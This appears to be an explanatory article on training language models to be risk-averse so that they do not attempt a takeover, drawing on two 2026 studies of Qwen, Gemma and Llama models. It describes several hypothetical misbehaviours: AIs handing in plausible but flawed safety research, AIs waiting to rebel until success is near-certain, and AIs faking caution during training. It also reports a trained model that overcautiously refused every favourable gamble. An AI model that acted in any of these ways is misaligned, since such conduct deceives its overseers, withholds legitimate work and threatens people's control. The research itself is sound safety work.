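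Safety research is hard to judge, so an AI that expects payment for plausible work may supply work that looks sound but isn't. Developers could audit some of it in depth, have another AI criticize it, or withhold payment until they can assess it. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, developers who pay five years later would have to raise an offer of $394 to about $633 to keep its value to the AI. Deferred payment gives the AI a reason to do work that will stand up to later assessment, but it can't help if a flawed plan does irreversible damage before anyone discovers the flaw.

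Another objection is that cautious AIs may just wait. An AI that is certain of receiving $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so it won't rebel until its chance of success exceeds 99.97%. By then, it may be impossible to stop. A reckless AI might try much earlier and fail, which would warn everyone.

A failed takeover attempt would serve as a warning, but the attempt might succeed. Developers could get evidence more safely from a cautious AI by paying it to reveal its goals and then studying it, though that evidence would probably alarm the public less than a failed takeover. Forethought hopes above all that AIs strong enough to do valuable research, but still unsure that a takeover would succeed, will help to align the more powerful ones that follow. Caution therefore gives developers more time, and its value depends on whether they use it.

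### From $100 gambles to astronomical ones

Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, but developers can train it on small gambles and hope that it applies the same caution to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether this happens. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it a safe "cooperate" option and a riskier option with a far larger prize. The stakes in training and testing differed by as much as 98 orders of magnitude.

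| Training method | Chose the safe option at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, which uses worked answers | 70% |
| Tie training, which adds examples with equally good options | 70% |
| Direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals as it runs | 39% |

Similar effects appeared in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate model to score answers, and it ranked cautious reasoning above reckless or overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. But recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one. They conclude that caution carries over to much higher stakes, but not consistently enough to be a reliable safeguard. A model that failed independently in 30% of such choices would get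 through ten without a failure only about 3% of the time.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make caution part of a model's character instead. They wrote twelve versions of a short constitution, a list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". The constitution also specified CARA with α = 0.01. A "teacher" copy of each model had the constitution in its prompt. A "student" copy without it answered 960 open-ended questions about uncertain decisions and learned to answer more as the teacher would. The questions contained no menus of gambles like those in the test.

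The table shows how often each model chose the CARA option, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes, with the most successful constitution.

| Model | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 85.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 87.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 87.8% |

All four models could act cautiously when the constitution was in their prompt, but only the Gemma models learned it well from training. They changed little over the first few million tokens and then improved sharply. Statements about what the model is ("I am risk-averse") worked better than rules about what to do in a given situation, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

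On these menus, Dhoot and colleagues compared the students with three of Zhang and colleagues' methods: supervised fine-tuning, tie training and direct preference optimization. Both Gemma students did better than all three. The smaller Qwen student did better than all but supervised fine-tuning, and the larger did better than all but direct preference optimization. The pattern reversed when the researchers changed the format, for instance by placing the choice inside a longer task or replacing numerical probabilities with words. The two Qwen students then chose the CARA option in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with at most 57% for the other methods, while each Gemma student did worse than at least one of those methods. The prompts may partly explain this reversal. In the menu test, the researchers told every model to think briefly, which conflicts with the constitution's advice to write the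 calculation out in full, but they gave the students no such instruction in the new formats. The comparison also slightly favors character training, because it uses the best of twelve students but only a single run of each other method.

Despite its high score, the student model, Gemma-4-31B, had learned to avoid risk altogether, much like the overcautious AI that prefers a small, safe theft to a fair wage. On 64 questions where the favorable gamble was the right choice even for a CARA agent, the student refused every gamble, while its teacher accepted them all. When asked how much of a budget to put into a gamble, the student was overcautious every time. Its median answer was 0%, and its median reply was two tokens long.

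Its caution also spread unevenly to other goods. With the best constitution, the student's rate of CARA choices rose from 23% to 81% for computing time, but stayed at 15% for lives saved and reached only 26% for a user's money. The last figure may not be a failure. The test counts only the CARA option as correct, but under the constitution, the model should follow the user's attitude to risk when it handles the user's resources.

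Training had little effect on the models' general knowledge, but it made all four more inclined to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Averaged over the twelve constitutions, the rate of impatient answers rose from 33% to 72% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 7% to 26% in Gemma-4-31B. Some of the increase in the Qwen model seems to come from the training method itself, since even a constitution about a small-town mineral museum raised its rate to 53%. Impatience would be a problem for deferred wages, because an AI that discounted the future at 50% a year instead of 10% would have to be offered about $3,000 in five years instead of $633.

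All of these choices were hypothetical, and a misaligned AI that understood its situation could give cautious answers in training while waiting for a real opportunity. Forethought suggests using real payments, and hopes that developers can instill caution before an AI is capable of such deception. It cites an experiment as evidence that models can learn caution quickly, in which GPT-4o began making cautious choices after one pass through 32 examples. Gemma's slow start suggests that character training, at least, may take longer.
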